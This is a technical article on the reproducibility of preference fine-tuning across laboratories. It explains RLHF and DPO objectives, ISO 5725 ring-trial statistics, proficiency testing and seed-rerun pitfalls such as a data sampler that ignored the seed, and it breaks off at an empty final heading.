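# Making the results of preference fine-tuning reproducible across laboratories

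## What preference fine-tuning does and what counts as the same result

Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which answers are better to change how a language model answers. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions with good answers. Preference fine-tuning shapes qualities for which nobody can write down a single correct answer, such as tone or how readily the model refuses a request. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

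A published account of preference fine-tuning describes the data, algorithm and settings used. Two laboratories can follow the same account and still produce models that behave differently. Whether that is a failure to reproduce the result depends on what counts as the result, and researchers have not agreed on this.

### The pipeline

Training starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep two copies of it. Training changes one, called the policy, while the other stays frozen as a reference.

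They then sample two or more answers to each prompt in a set. The same prompt can produce different answers because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software draws one at random. In early work, paid annotators judged which answer was better. Much open work now uses another language model as the rater, and some developers skip the rating. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the preferred answers came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). The theory is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

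The data now consist of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Most methods connect such pairs to numerical scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

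Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the sign $\succ$ means "is preferable to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the probability that one is preferred to the other is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. The raw scores of two laboratories are therefore not comparable, even if both have captured exactly the same preferences.

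From here there are two common routes. One goes through a reward model, a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights; this makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible. They then train the policy to raise its score:

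$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the frozen reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers sampled from the policy. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without this penalty, the policy would drift towards text unlike the reward model's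 training data, where a high score no longer tracks what people like. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights in small steps.

The other route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective. That objective has an exact solution:

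$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. In theory, the reference model, the reward function and $\beta$ determine the outcome, so two laboratories that share all three should arrive at the same model. But $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation. PPO only approximates the solution, by random sampling, and how close it gets depends partly on when the developers stop training.

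Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for $r$ instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. Write $g_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable, or less, training has made answer $y$. The loss is then an average over all the preference pairs:

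$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The loss depends only on how much more the preferred answer has gained in probability than the rejected one, and it falls as that gap grows. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, the rejected one more so, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. The preference pairs do not determine where it goes, so two policies could fit the same pairs equally well and still differ in the probabilities they give to all other answers.

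The last step is to test the model. A common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, often itself a language model, prefers the new model's answer to a fixed alternative. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Safety tests more often count refusals, again using a model to label each answer.

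### Where two laboratories can diverge

While rebuilding a pipeline that OpenAI had published in 2020, Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 implementation details that matter, many of which don't appear in the formulas above. Taken in order, the pipeline has at least eight places where two laboratories can differ.

1. The starting checkpoint. Using the same pretraining data is not enough: Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from different pretraining runs on the same data refuse different prompts after the same safety training.
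2. The prompts. OpenAI's summarisation code shortens an overlong post by dropping its last paragraph. A laboratory that simply cuts at the token limit trains on different text.
3. The annotators. Two pools of people may disagree, and so may two machine raters. GPT-4, for example, is known to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own.
4. The reward model. Its new output layer starts from random weights, and here OpenAI's paper and code conflict. By Huang and colleagues' account the paper gives the scale of those weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, while the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. For a width of 2,048 the second number is 45 times the first.
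5. Code and hardware. Many scripts reuse the end-of-text token as padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Training ignores padding, so the model gets no practice at ending an answer and tends to run on. Hardware adds its own variation, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding errors then differ from run to run.
6. The seed. This number fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. When the policy learns from its own samples, a new seed also leads to different answers and hence different rewards on the same data, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out.
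7. The choice of final checkpoint. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates (the size of each training step), repeating the best settings with several seeds and keeping the strongest model. The Olmo 3 team passed over the checkpoints with the best chat scores in favour of one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.
8. The judge model and the test settings. Rerunning one test on one unchanged model already moves the score, with standard deviations that ranged from 0.16 to 1.48 points across the benchmarks the Olmo 3 team tracked. Single refusals can flip as well, partly because the judge is inconsistent, according to *The Instability of Safety* (2025).

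How a laboratory chooses its final checkpoint usually gets too little scrutiny. If it trains twenty models and publishes the best, the published score is partly due to luck. A second laboratory that follows the recipe exactly but trains only one model should expect a lower score.

### Four meanings of "reproduced"

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed how scientists have defined reproducibility and found no common definition. One reason is that "result" can refer to the raw outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome or the conclusion. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes the same distinction and notes that agreement on the conclusion is often easier to reach than agreement on the outcome. For preference fine-tuning, it helps to divide results slightly differently, according to which of four things a second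 laboratory has to match.

The strictest standard is identical weights, meaning that every number in the second model equals its counterpart in the first. This is easy to check but hard to achieve by retraining. Chang and colleagues and *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of a fine-tuning method, both report that copying the seed is not enough on ordinary settings. Publishing the weights lets others check a paper's calculations without retraining, but it does not show whether the training recipe works. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, states that its released weights reproduce every reported analysis exactly, but that running its training again would not reproduce the weights.

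A more practical requirement is the same score within a stated interval, such as a win rate of 50% plus or minus four points. On 500 independent test prompts, a win rate of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 95% interval is roughly 4.4 points either way. That interval reflects only how much this one checkpoint's score would vary on other prompts of the same kind, so it can't show how much the score would vary across training runs or laboratories. Measurement scientists call the spread within one laboratory "repeatability" and the spread between laboratories "reproducibility", and they estimate both with ring trials, in which several laboratories measure the same item.

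Often the question is only which recipe to use, and then getting the same ranking of recipes counts as getting the same result. If one laboratory finds that DPO beats PPO by five points, and another with a harsher judge gets lower scores for both but the same order, the second has reproduced the finding. Rankings are unreliable when the recipes perform too similarly. In one comparison of DPO variants over five seeds each, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that only one variant had a statistically significant difference from plain DPO, and it was worse. Other laboratories can't be expected to reproduce the order of the remaining variants.

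The remaining meaning is the same profile of behaviour, where the two models do the same things on the same prompts. Models with the same averages can still differ in this respect. Suppose two models from one recipe each have a win rate of 55%, and both are tested on 100 borderline requests, 50 about medicine doses and 50 about picking locks. The first model refuses only 20 of the medical requests, and the second refuses only 20 of the lock requests. Both have a refusal rate of 20%, so a table of averages would show a perfect replication. Yet they have no refusals in common, they treat 40 of the 100 requests differently, and the correlation between their refusals is slightly negative, at −0.25. The difference would matter to a hospital choosing between them, because only the first model refuses medical requests.

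Two models with identical weights will behave the same way and get the same scores if they are tested identically. Models that behave the same way on each prompt in a set will also have the same refusal rate on that set. But models with the same refusal rate may refuse different prompts, and models that behave the same way on every prompt tested may still have different weights. Yet matching average scores are the evidence a replication is most likely to offer.

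### What one run in one laboratory can support

Suppose a laboratory trains one model with method A and one with method B, finds fewer harmful answers from B, and announces that B is safer. That claim is based on only two training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in its most extreme case, a small Llama model trained with the same data and settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. (This was ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, not preference fine-tuning.) With that much variation, two runs of method A could differ by 0.09, so a difference of that size between A and B would not be enough to show that B is safer.

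A single run is sometimes enough. *The learner who does not learn* trained each condition once and concedes that it has no estimate of run-to-run variance. But the failure it reports occurred in 100% of cases at every adapter size tried, and it is hard to see how an unlucky seed would cause that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) bases its main figures on one fine-tuning run per setting, but in a single setting it trained five models on different samples of documents to get a sense of the spread. Single runs become unreliable when the differences between methods are small, and a choice between two respectable methods will often depend on a small difference.

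The compute required explains some of the habit. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs, so a laboratory may be reluctant to train the finished model again just to get an error bar. But the preference stage can take much less compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, a full sweep of learning rates with DPO took about 18 hours, on 64 processors per job. A well-funded group could therefore repeat that stage with several seeds. However, the laboratory's annotators, code and judge model would stay the same, so the repeated runs would not reveal whether method B's advantage depends on one of them.

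## How a ring trial separates noise within a laboratory from differences between laboratories

Repeated runs in one laboratory show how much chance affects the score, but not how much the laboratory's own annotators, code and judge model affect it. A ring trial can estimate both, because several laboratories each measure the same item more than once. The usual design comes from ISO 5725, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization has published in some form since the 1980s, mainly for physical and chemical measurements.

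### The design

The organisers send every participant samples of one material and a written method that all must follow. The samples must be identical when they are sent and remain so until the laboratories measure them. Within each laboratory, the same operator repeats the measurement on the same equipment over a short period. ISO calls these repeatability conditions. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and the item stay the same, but the laboratory, the operator and the equipment change. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), an unchanged reprint of ISO's 1994 text, describes repeatability as the smallest variation to expect from a method and reproducibility as the largest. A laboratory that reran its own recipe with a different judge model would be working under conditions between these two.

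The repeats also have to be independent. An operator who remembers the first reading may nudge the second towards it, so the organisers sometimes label the samples with codes that hide which ones are identical. A laboratory training language models could make the same mistake by looking harder for bugs when the result of a second run differs from the first.

For preference fine-tuning, the organisers have to decide what "item" to send to the laboratories. If they send a finished model, the trial measures how much laboratories differ in testing. If they send a starting checkpoint, a dataset and instructions, each "measurement" consists of training a model and then testing it, so the results reflect differences in both.

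Large differences between laboratory averages may mean that the written method isn't detailed enough, and ISO asks the organisers to report this to whoever maintains the method. A trial could expose problems like the one in OpenAI's summarisation work, where the paper and the code give different scales for the reward model's initial weights. Some laboratories would follow the paper and others the code, and any effect on the scores would show up as a difference between laboratories.

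### The variance model

ISO 5725 treats each result as a sum of three parts:

$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $y$ is one result, such as the win rate of one trained model. The general mean $m$ is the average that all laboratories using the method would get for this item. The laboratory effect $B$ is the amount by which one laboratory's results tend to be above or below $m$. The repeat error $e$ is the random part of a single measurement. $B$ stays the same each time a laboratory repeats the measurement, so repeats within one laboratory differ only because of $e$. Any spread between laboratory averages beyond what $e$ would produce has to come from $B$.

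In many technical fields, as Standards Malaysia notes, the method itself defines the quantity being measured, so there is no independent true value to compare with the general mean. A win rate is like this, because it depends on a particular judge, set of prompts and set of alternative answers. A ring trial can show how closely laboratories agree on a win rate, but not whether it reflects what people want from a model.

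Three variances describe the spread:

- The repeatability variance, $\sigma_r^2$, is the variance of $e$.
- The between-laboratory variance, $\sigma_L^2$, is the variance of $B$.
- The reproducibility variance is their sum, $\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$.

The variances add because the model treats $B$ and $e$ as independent. The standard deviations, which are their square roots, do not add.

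Users of a method often want to know how far apart two results can be before they should worry. The difference between two independent results has twice the variance of one result, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. With a normal distribution, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 of those standard deviations, and $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}$ is about 2.8. This gives two limits:

$$r = 2.8\,\sigma_r \qquad\qquad R = 2.8\,\sigma_R$$

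Two results from one laboratory should differ by more than the repeatability limit $r$ only about one time in 20. Two results from different laboratories should differ by more than the reproducibility limit $R$ about equally rarely.

"Reproducibility" here is an amount of spread, so a large reproducibility standard deviation ($\sigma_R$) means poor agreement. Machine learning researchers may instead use the word to mean that someone else got the same numbers or reached the same conclusion. A paper can be reproducible in either of their senses even if its method has a large $\sigma_R$.

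### An invented example

Suppose four laboratories receive the same starting checkpoint, preference data and instructions. Each trains three models with different seeds and measures each model's win rate as a percentage. These numbers are invented.

| Laboratory | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 63 | 62 | 62 | 1.0 |
| B | 66 | 65 | 67 | 66 | 1.0 |
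| C | 60 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 1.0 |
| D | 64 | 66 | 65 | 65 | 1.0 |

The repeatability variance is the average of the four within-laboratory variances. Each is 1.0, so the repeatability standard deviation is also 1.0. (Real laboratories would never match so neatly.)

The laboratory averages have a mean of 63.25 and a variance of 7.58. Not all of that comes from laboratory effects. An average of three noisy runs is itself a little noisy, with a variance of $1.0/3 = 0.33$, which has to come off:

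$$s_L^2 = 7.58 - 0.33 = 7.25 \qquad\qquad s_R^2 = 7.25 + 1.0 = 8.25$$

The letter $s$ marks an estimate of the unknown $\sigma$. The between-laboratory standard deviation is therefore about 2.7 and the reproducibility standard deviation about 2.9. Two runs in one laboratory may differ by up to 2.8 points without raising suspicion, and two runs in different laboratories by up to about 8 points.

Four laboratories are too few to estimate these figures precisely. Standards Malaysia gives a planning formula for how far an estimated standard deviation is likely to fall from the true one. With four laboratories, three runs each and the ratio of $s_R$ to $s_r$ found here, the estimated reproducibility standard deviation could be about 74% above or below the true value. Organisers commonly recruit between 8 and 15 laboratories, and beyond 20 the estimates improve slowly. When the reproducibility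 standard deviation is more than twice the repeatability standard deviation, as in this example, asking each laboratory for more than two results gains little.

### Why one laboratory's error bar misleads

Laboratory B could report a win rate of 66% from its three runs, with a 95% interval from 63.5 to 68.5. Laboratory C could report 60%, with an interval from 57.5 to 62.5. Both laboratories' arithmetic is correct, but the intervals don't overlap, and the general mean of 63.25 lies outside both.

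Each interval shows where that laboratory's own average would probably settle if it kept training with new seeds, but readers usually want to know what would happen if they used the recipe themselves. With the example's figures, an interval this wide around one laboratory's average would miss another laboratory's long-run average about half the time.

In a way, running more seeds makes this worse, because it shrinks the error bar without removing the laboratory effect. A laboratory's average over $n$ runs varies around the general mean with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2/n}$, which is 2.87 points for one run, 2.75 for three and 2.69 for a hundred. After a hundred runs, the laboratory could report an error bar of 0.2 points even though its average was still nearly as far from the general mean as a single run would be.

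Spreading the runs over more laboratories gives a much more precise estimate of the general mean. Twelve runs in one laboratory estimate it with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while three runs in each of four laboratories reduce that to 1.4. One run in each of twelve laboratories would reduce it to 0.8, but then nobody could separate $B$ from $e$. For this reason, the basic model in ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022), a standard on statistics for comparing laboratories, leaves out the laboratory term when each participant reports a single result. The literature on preference fine-tuning has the same problem when one group's single run disagrees with another's. The gap may come from seeds or from laboratories, and nobody can tell which from the two numbers alone.

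When a laboratory compares two methods in-house, any laboratory effect that is the same for both cancels out. For example, if its judge model adds three points to every method's score, those points disappear when the laboratory subtracts one score from the other. But the effect may differ between methods. A judge that favours long answers will raise the score of whichever method makes the policy more verbose, and another laboratory with a different judge might find that the other method scores higher. A ring trial can check for this if every laboratory trains a policy with each method and the organisers analyse the differences between the two methods' scores instead of the raw scores.

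ISO's *Guidance for the use of repeatability, reproducibility and trueness estimates* (2010) explains how a laboratory can use the reproducibility standard deviation from an earlier trial as the starting point for its own uncertainty, instead of needing a new trial for every result. The laboratory must first check that its bias and repeat errors are in line with that trial, and it must add an allowance for anything the trial didn't cover. In the invented example, a single run with a win rate of 66% would have an interval of about 5.6 points either way, compared with 2.0 from the repeat error alone. The guidance does not cover using repeatability data alone, which is all a laboratory has when it has only varied the seed.

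### Proficiency testing

Proficiency testing uses the same kind of exercise as ISO 5725, but to evaluate the laboratories rather than a method. The laboratories normally measure the item with their routine methods. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of the organisations that run these schemes.

Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, describe a typical round. The organiser distributes the samples and sets a deadline. Participants can't correct or withdraw a result once they have submitted it, since checking and reporting are part of what the round tests. Only after the deadline does the organiser reveal the assigned value, its best estimate of the right answer, and give each laboratory a z-score:

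$$z = \frac{x - x_a}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $x_a$ is the assigned value and $\sigma_p$ is a standard deviation that represents acceptable performance. A z-score of 0 means that the laboratory's result equals the assigned value. By convention, a laboratory looks for a cause if its score is beyond ±2 and takes corrective action if its score reaches ±3. A laboratory with no bias and a standard deviation equal to $\sigma_p$ would score outside ±2 about one time in 20 and outside ±3 about three times in 1,000, so an isolated 2.3 is nothing to worry about. Thompson and colleagues also caution against reading much into the exact cut-offs, since a score of 2.9 should be almost as worrying as 3.1.

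The assigned value can come from a reference laboratory, a group of expert laboratories or a certified reference material (a sample whose properties are already established). Most often it is a consensus of the participants' own results. This is cheap, and in analytical chemistry it usually lands close to independent reference values. It can still fail when most participants share the same bias, because the few laboratories with correct results then get bad scores. This is a serious risk for language models, because if nearly every laboratory used the same judge model, that model's bias toward long answers would be built into the consensus.

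A consensus also needs protection from extreme results. Suppose a fifth laboratory joins the invented trial, and its models' answers ramble because its script reuses the end-of-text token as padding. Its average win rate is 30%. Suppose also that users of the results accept a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| Laboratory | Average win rate | z-score from the median (62) | z-score from the ordinary mean (56.6) |
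|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 66 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| C | 60 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| D | 65 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| E | 30 | −12.8 | −10.6 |

With the ordinary mean, one broken script makes laboratories B and D look as if they need to take action. The script barely affects the median. Thompson and colleagues prefer another robust average, the Huber mean, when the results are roughly symmetrical. Its calculation starts near the middle of the results, pulls distant values in to a set limit, takes the average and repeats the process until the average settles. The Huber mean uses more of the information in the data than the median does, but the median works better for lopsided results.

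A real scheme would not issue these scores, because a consensus from fewer than about 15 participants is too uncertain. Thompson and colleagues recommend withholding z-scores when that uncertainty is large compared with $\sigma_p$.

The choice of $\sigma_p$ matters as much as the assigned value. If users needed a standard deviation of 1 point, laboratory B's score for the same result would rise from 1.6 to 4.0. Thompson and colleagues recommend basing $\sigma_p$ on how the results will be used and publishing it before the samples go out. Some schemes instead use the spread of the participants' results, so about 95% of laboratories pass in each round, however badly they all perform.

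An outlier is a result that is inconsistent with the others. A bad z-score does not necessarily indicate one, because a strict $\sigma_p$ can give a laboratory a score of 3 even when its result is close to the rest. Organisers following the protocol first remove results that are plainly invalid or extreme, such as those more than 50% away from the median. This would exclude laboratory E from the consensus, though it would still get a score. The organisers then plot the remaining results. Two separate peaks may mean that two groups of laboratories are using different methods, for example if one follows a paper and the other follows its code. If outside information shows which group is right, its peak can supply the assigned value. Otherwise the organisers should not set a consensus value or score any laboratory.

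Outliers raise a different question in an ISO 5725 trial, which aims to estimate the spread. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the latest edition of the part on repeatability and reproducibility, includes Cochran's test and Grubbs' tests. Cochran's test checks for a laboratory whose repeats scatter unusually widely, and Grubbs' tests check for outlying values, such as a laboratory average far from the rest. Removing laboratory E would show fairly how the method performs when people carry it out properly, but it would hide how easily they can get it wrong. For a recipe that many groups will run with their own scripts, knowing how easily it goes wrong may be more useful, so the organisers should publish the trial's results with and without the outliers.

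Proficiency scores are easy to misuse. Laboratories show them to customers, so they are tempted to take more care over the test sample than over routine work, and Thompson and colleagues concede that organisers mostly can't detect this. A model developer could similarly train ten models and submit the best. The protocol also advises against league tables, because a laboratory's rank varies more from round to round than its scores do.

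### Assumptions that preference data strain

The ISO 5725 model applies only to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, although that value may summarise many observations (ISO, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, 2023). A win rate over 500 prompts is close enough to continuous, but a single rating from 1 to 5 doesn't qualify because it is ordinal. Differences between values on an ordinal scale have no arithmetic meaning (Theodorsson, *Glossary*, 2022), so the step from 1 to 2 may be much bigger than the step from 4 to 5.

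The sampling error of a win rate shrinks near the ends of its range. On 500 prompts, it is about 2.2 points at a win rate of 50% but only 0.6 points at 98%, so a repeatability figure from one level does not apply to the other. ISO's remedy is to report the figures separately for each level. Because a single refusal rate does not show which prompts a model refuses, the organisers would also have to treat refusals of medical and lock-picking requests as separate measurands.

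The analysis also assumes that repeat errors are about the same size in every laboratory, with results clustered around one peak. Results from reinforcement learning may not fit this assumption. Suppose one run in ten collapses and produces a useless model. A laboratory that trains three times has a 73% chance of seeing no collapse, and if it sees none, it will report a small standard deviation. Another laboratory with the same underlying risk sees one collapse and reports a very large standard deviation, so the average of the two variances doesn't describe the results of either laboratory.

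The instructions for a trial also have to state which step each repeat starts from. If a laboratory trains one reward model and then runs PPO against it with three seeds, luck in training that reward model affects all three results equally. The analysis will therefore count it as part of the laboratory effect $B$, even though training a new reward model in the same laboratory might remove it.

The participants should also represent the laboratories that will use the method. ISO would ideally choose them at random and warns that volunteers may not be typical. Few organisations can train large models, and those that can often share software libraries, open datasets and judge models. A bug in a shared library would shift everyone's results together, moving $m$ and leaving $\sigma_L$ small, so close agreement could partly reflect shared tools. If the question concerns only two particular developers,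 they would do better to measure the difference between themselves directly than to estimate a general distribution of laboratory effects.

The hardest assumption to defend is that disagreement between annotators is error. Two chemists who disagree about the lead in a sample can't both be right, but annotators in Lagos and Oslo who prefer different answers may both be reporting their preferences accurately. If each laboratory recruits its own annotators, $B$ includes that disagreement along with the effects of padding bugs and badly chosen learning rates. Clearer instructions could get rid of the bugs. They could also make the annotators agree by telling them which answers to prefer, but then the trial would no longer measure what those people want.

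## Experiments that change only the seed

The simplest way for a laboratory to repeat an experiment is to rerun its own recipe with a new seed. The data, code, judge model and settings stay the same, so the spread of scores estimates the repeatability standard deviation, $\sigma_r$. Few groups publish such reruns, and those that do seldom use more than five seeds. Several of the most informative reruns involve supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without preference data.

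### What the seed controls

In supervised fine-tuning, the seed determines the order of the training examples. Order matters because each update starts from the weights the previous update left. The learning rate also usually rises at the start of a run and falls towards the end, so an example that comes up late moves the weights less than it would have in the middle. Many laboratories save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains pairs of small added matrices. The seed also determines the random starting values of one matrix in each pair.

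When a laboratory trains all of a model's weights with DPO, every run starts from the same model, and the seed usually changes only the order of the preference pairs. When it trains a reward model, the seed also sets the initial weights of a new output layer. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which answers the policy samples. A policy that happens to find a correct solution early gets a reward for it, becomes more likely to produce similar solutions, and so collects more rewards.

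The seed can also change the same model's score from one test to the next if the software samples answers at random. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable next token, the seed has no effect.

Papers that report using three seeds may have varied different sources of randomness. For example, a laboratory might sample answers once to build its preference pairs and then train on those pairs three times, which varies the randomness in training but not in sampling.

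### Twenty versions of DPO

One large set of seed reruns is in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, for which Xiaoyi Li trained about 240 Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in a single software framework called OXRL. Most of the results are scores on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and a model gets credit only if its final answer is exactly right and in the required format. The DPO runs used preference pairs made from the model's own answers to the training problems, without human judgments. The spread in arithmetic scores may be a poor guide to the spread in tone or refusals.

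In the main experiment on preference methods, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 related methods, using five seeds for each. Li then used a t-test to compare each of the 19 with plain DPO. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if all the methods were equally good, so Li divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.0026.

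Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and needs no reference model, averaged 53.9%. This 4.1-point gain was not significant at the corrected threshold (p = 0.013), and no other variant did significantly better than plain DPO. SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

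These results don't show that the other variants are equivalent to DPO. The paper states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but this looks wrong. With five runs per method, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 20%, even before the correction, and reaching 80% would take about 26 runs per method. With plain DPO's reported standard deviation of 2.27 points and the corrected threshold, a variant would need a true advantage of at least 5.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing. The experiment can rule out very large gains, but it would probably have missed a real gain of 3 points.

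### A data sampler that ignored the seed

After the original runs, Li discovered that changing the seed had not affected most of them. The framework, OXRL, shuffled the data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler. The sampler's seed defaults to zero, and OXRL never passed it the run's seed, so every run used the examples in the same order. Three DPO runs with different seeds each scored exactly 51.18%, and a table of results would have shown a standard deviation of zero.

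This kind of fault is dangerous because it looks like excellent repeatability while tying every score to one arbitrary data order. When Li fixed the sampler and retrained DPO with three seeds, the scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original. SimPO's score fell further, from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%. A quick comparison of the final weights from two runs with different seeds would have caught the problem. If the weights are byte-identical, the seed is not reaching the training code.

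The paper now contains three different pictures of plain DPO at the same model size:

| Runs | Seeds | Average score (%) | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the fault | 3 | 51.18 | 0 |
| After the fix | 3 | 49.08 | 0.61 |
| Comparison of 20 methods | 5 | 49.76 | 2.27 |

The paper does not explain why the last two standard deviations differ so much. A small part of the gap comes from how they were calculated. The 0.61 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, as is standard for a sample, gives 0.75. The 2.27 seems to have been calculated the second way, since that assumption reproduces the reported p-value for ORPO.

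Chance could account for the rest. A standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very imprecise. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval around 0.75 is 0.4 to 4.7 points. The interval around 2.27 is 1.4 to 6.5, so a true value of 2, for example, would be compatible with both.

According to the paper's appendix, 12 of the 20 methods ended with byte-identical training losses across all five seeds, which is what the sampler fault would produce. Yet the test scores of all 20 methods varied across seeds, with standard deviations of at least 0.60. If the fault had made the models identical, greedy decoding should have given them identical scores. Either the models differed despite their matching losses, or something in the testing varied. Until someone determines which, 2.27 is not a safe estimate of the spread between seeds.

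The main finding, that none of the variants beats DPO, depends on DPO's standard deviation. If it were 0.75 and nothing else changed, ORPO's gain would easily pass the corrected threshold, and so would the 2.6-point gain of IPO, a variant with a squared loss. In the reruns after the fix, IPO's worst score (52.01%) was more than two points above DPO's best. I would not count these results as proof that IPO is better at school mathematics, but the main finding is less secure than one would expect from 100 training runs.

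### Rankings that change with model size

Li also compared five of the methods at 7 billion parameters, where the order almost reverses:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion, strict format (%) | 7 billion, flexible format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

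Of the ten pairs of methods, only IPO and KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) keep the same order under strict scoring. But the 7-billion-parameter results amount to one run per method, because Li reran the corrected sampler only on smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter model, two DPO runs with the corrected sampler scored 16.45% and 12.43%. If larger models vary as much, SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily disappear with another seed.

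The last column suggests another reason for caution, because the ranking depends on the scoring rule. Flexible scoring accepts a correct number even when the model ignores the required format. Under that rule, SimPO drops from first place to fourth and DPO leads. DPO outperforms supervised fine-tuning at this size under both rules.

The methods also differed mainly on the task that Li trained on. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods (supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a reinforcement learning method) differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by 0.54 points on a set of harder mathematics problems. Another laboratory that tested the same checkpoints only on the harder problems would have little chance of reproducing the GSM8K ranking.

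### Reruns that measured behaviour

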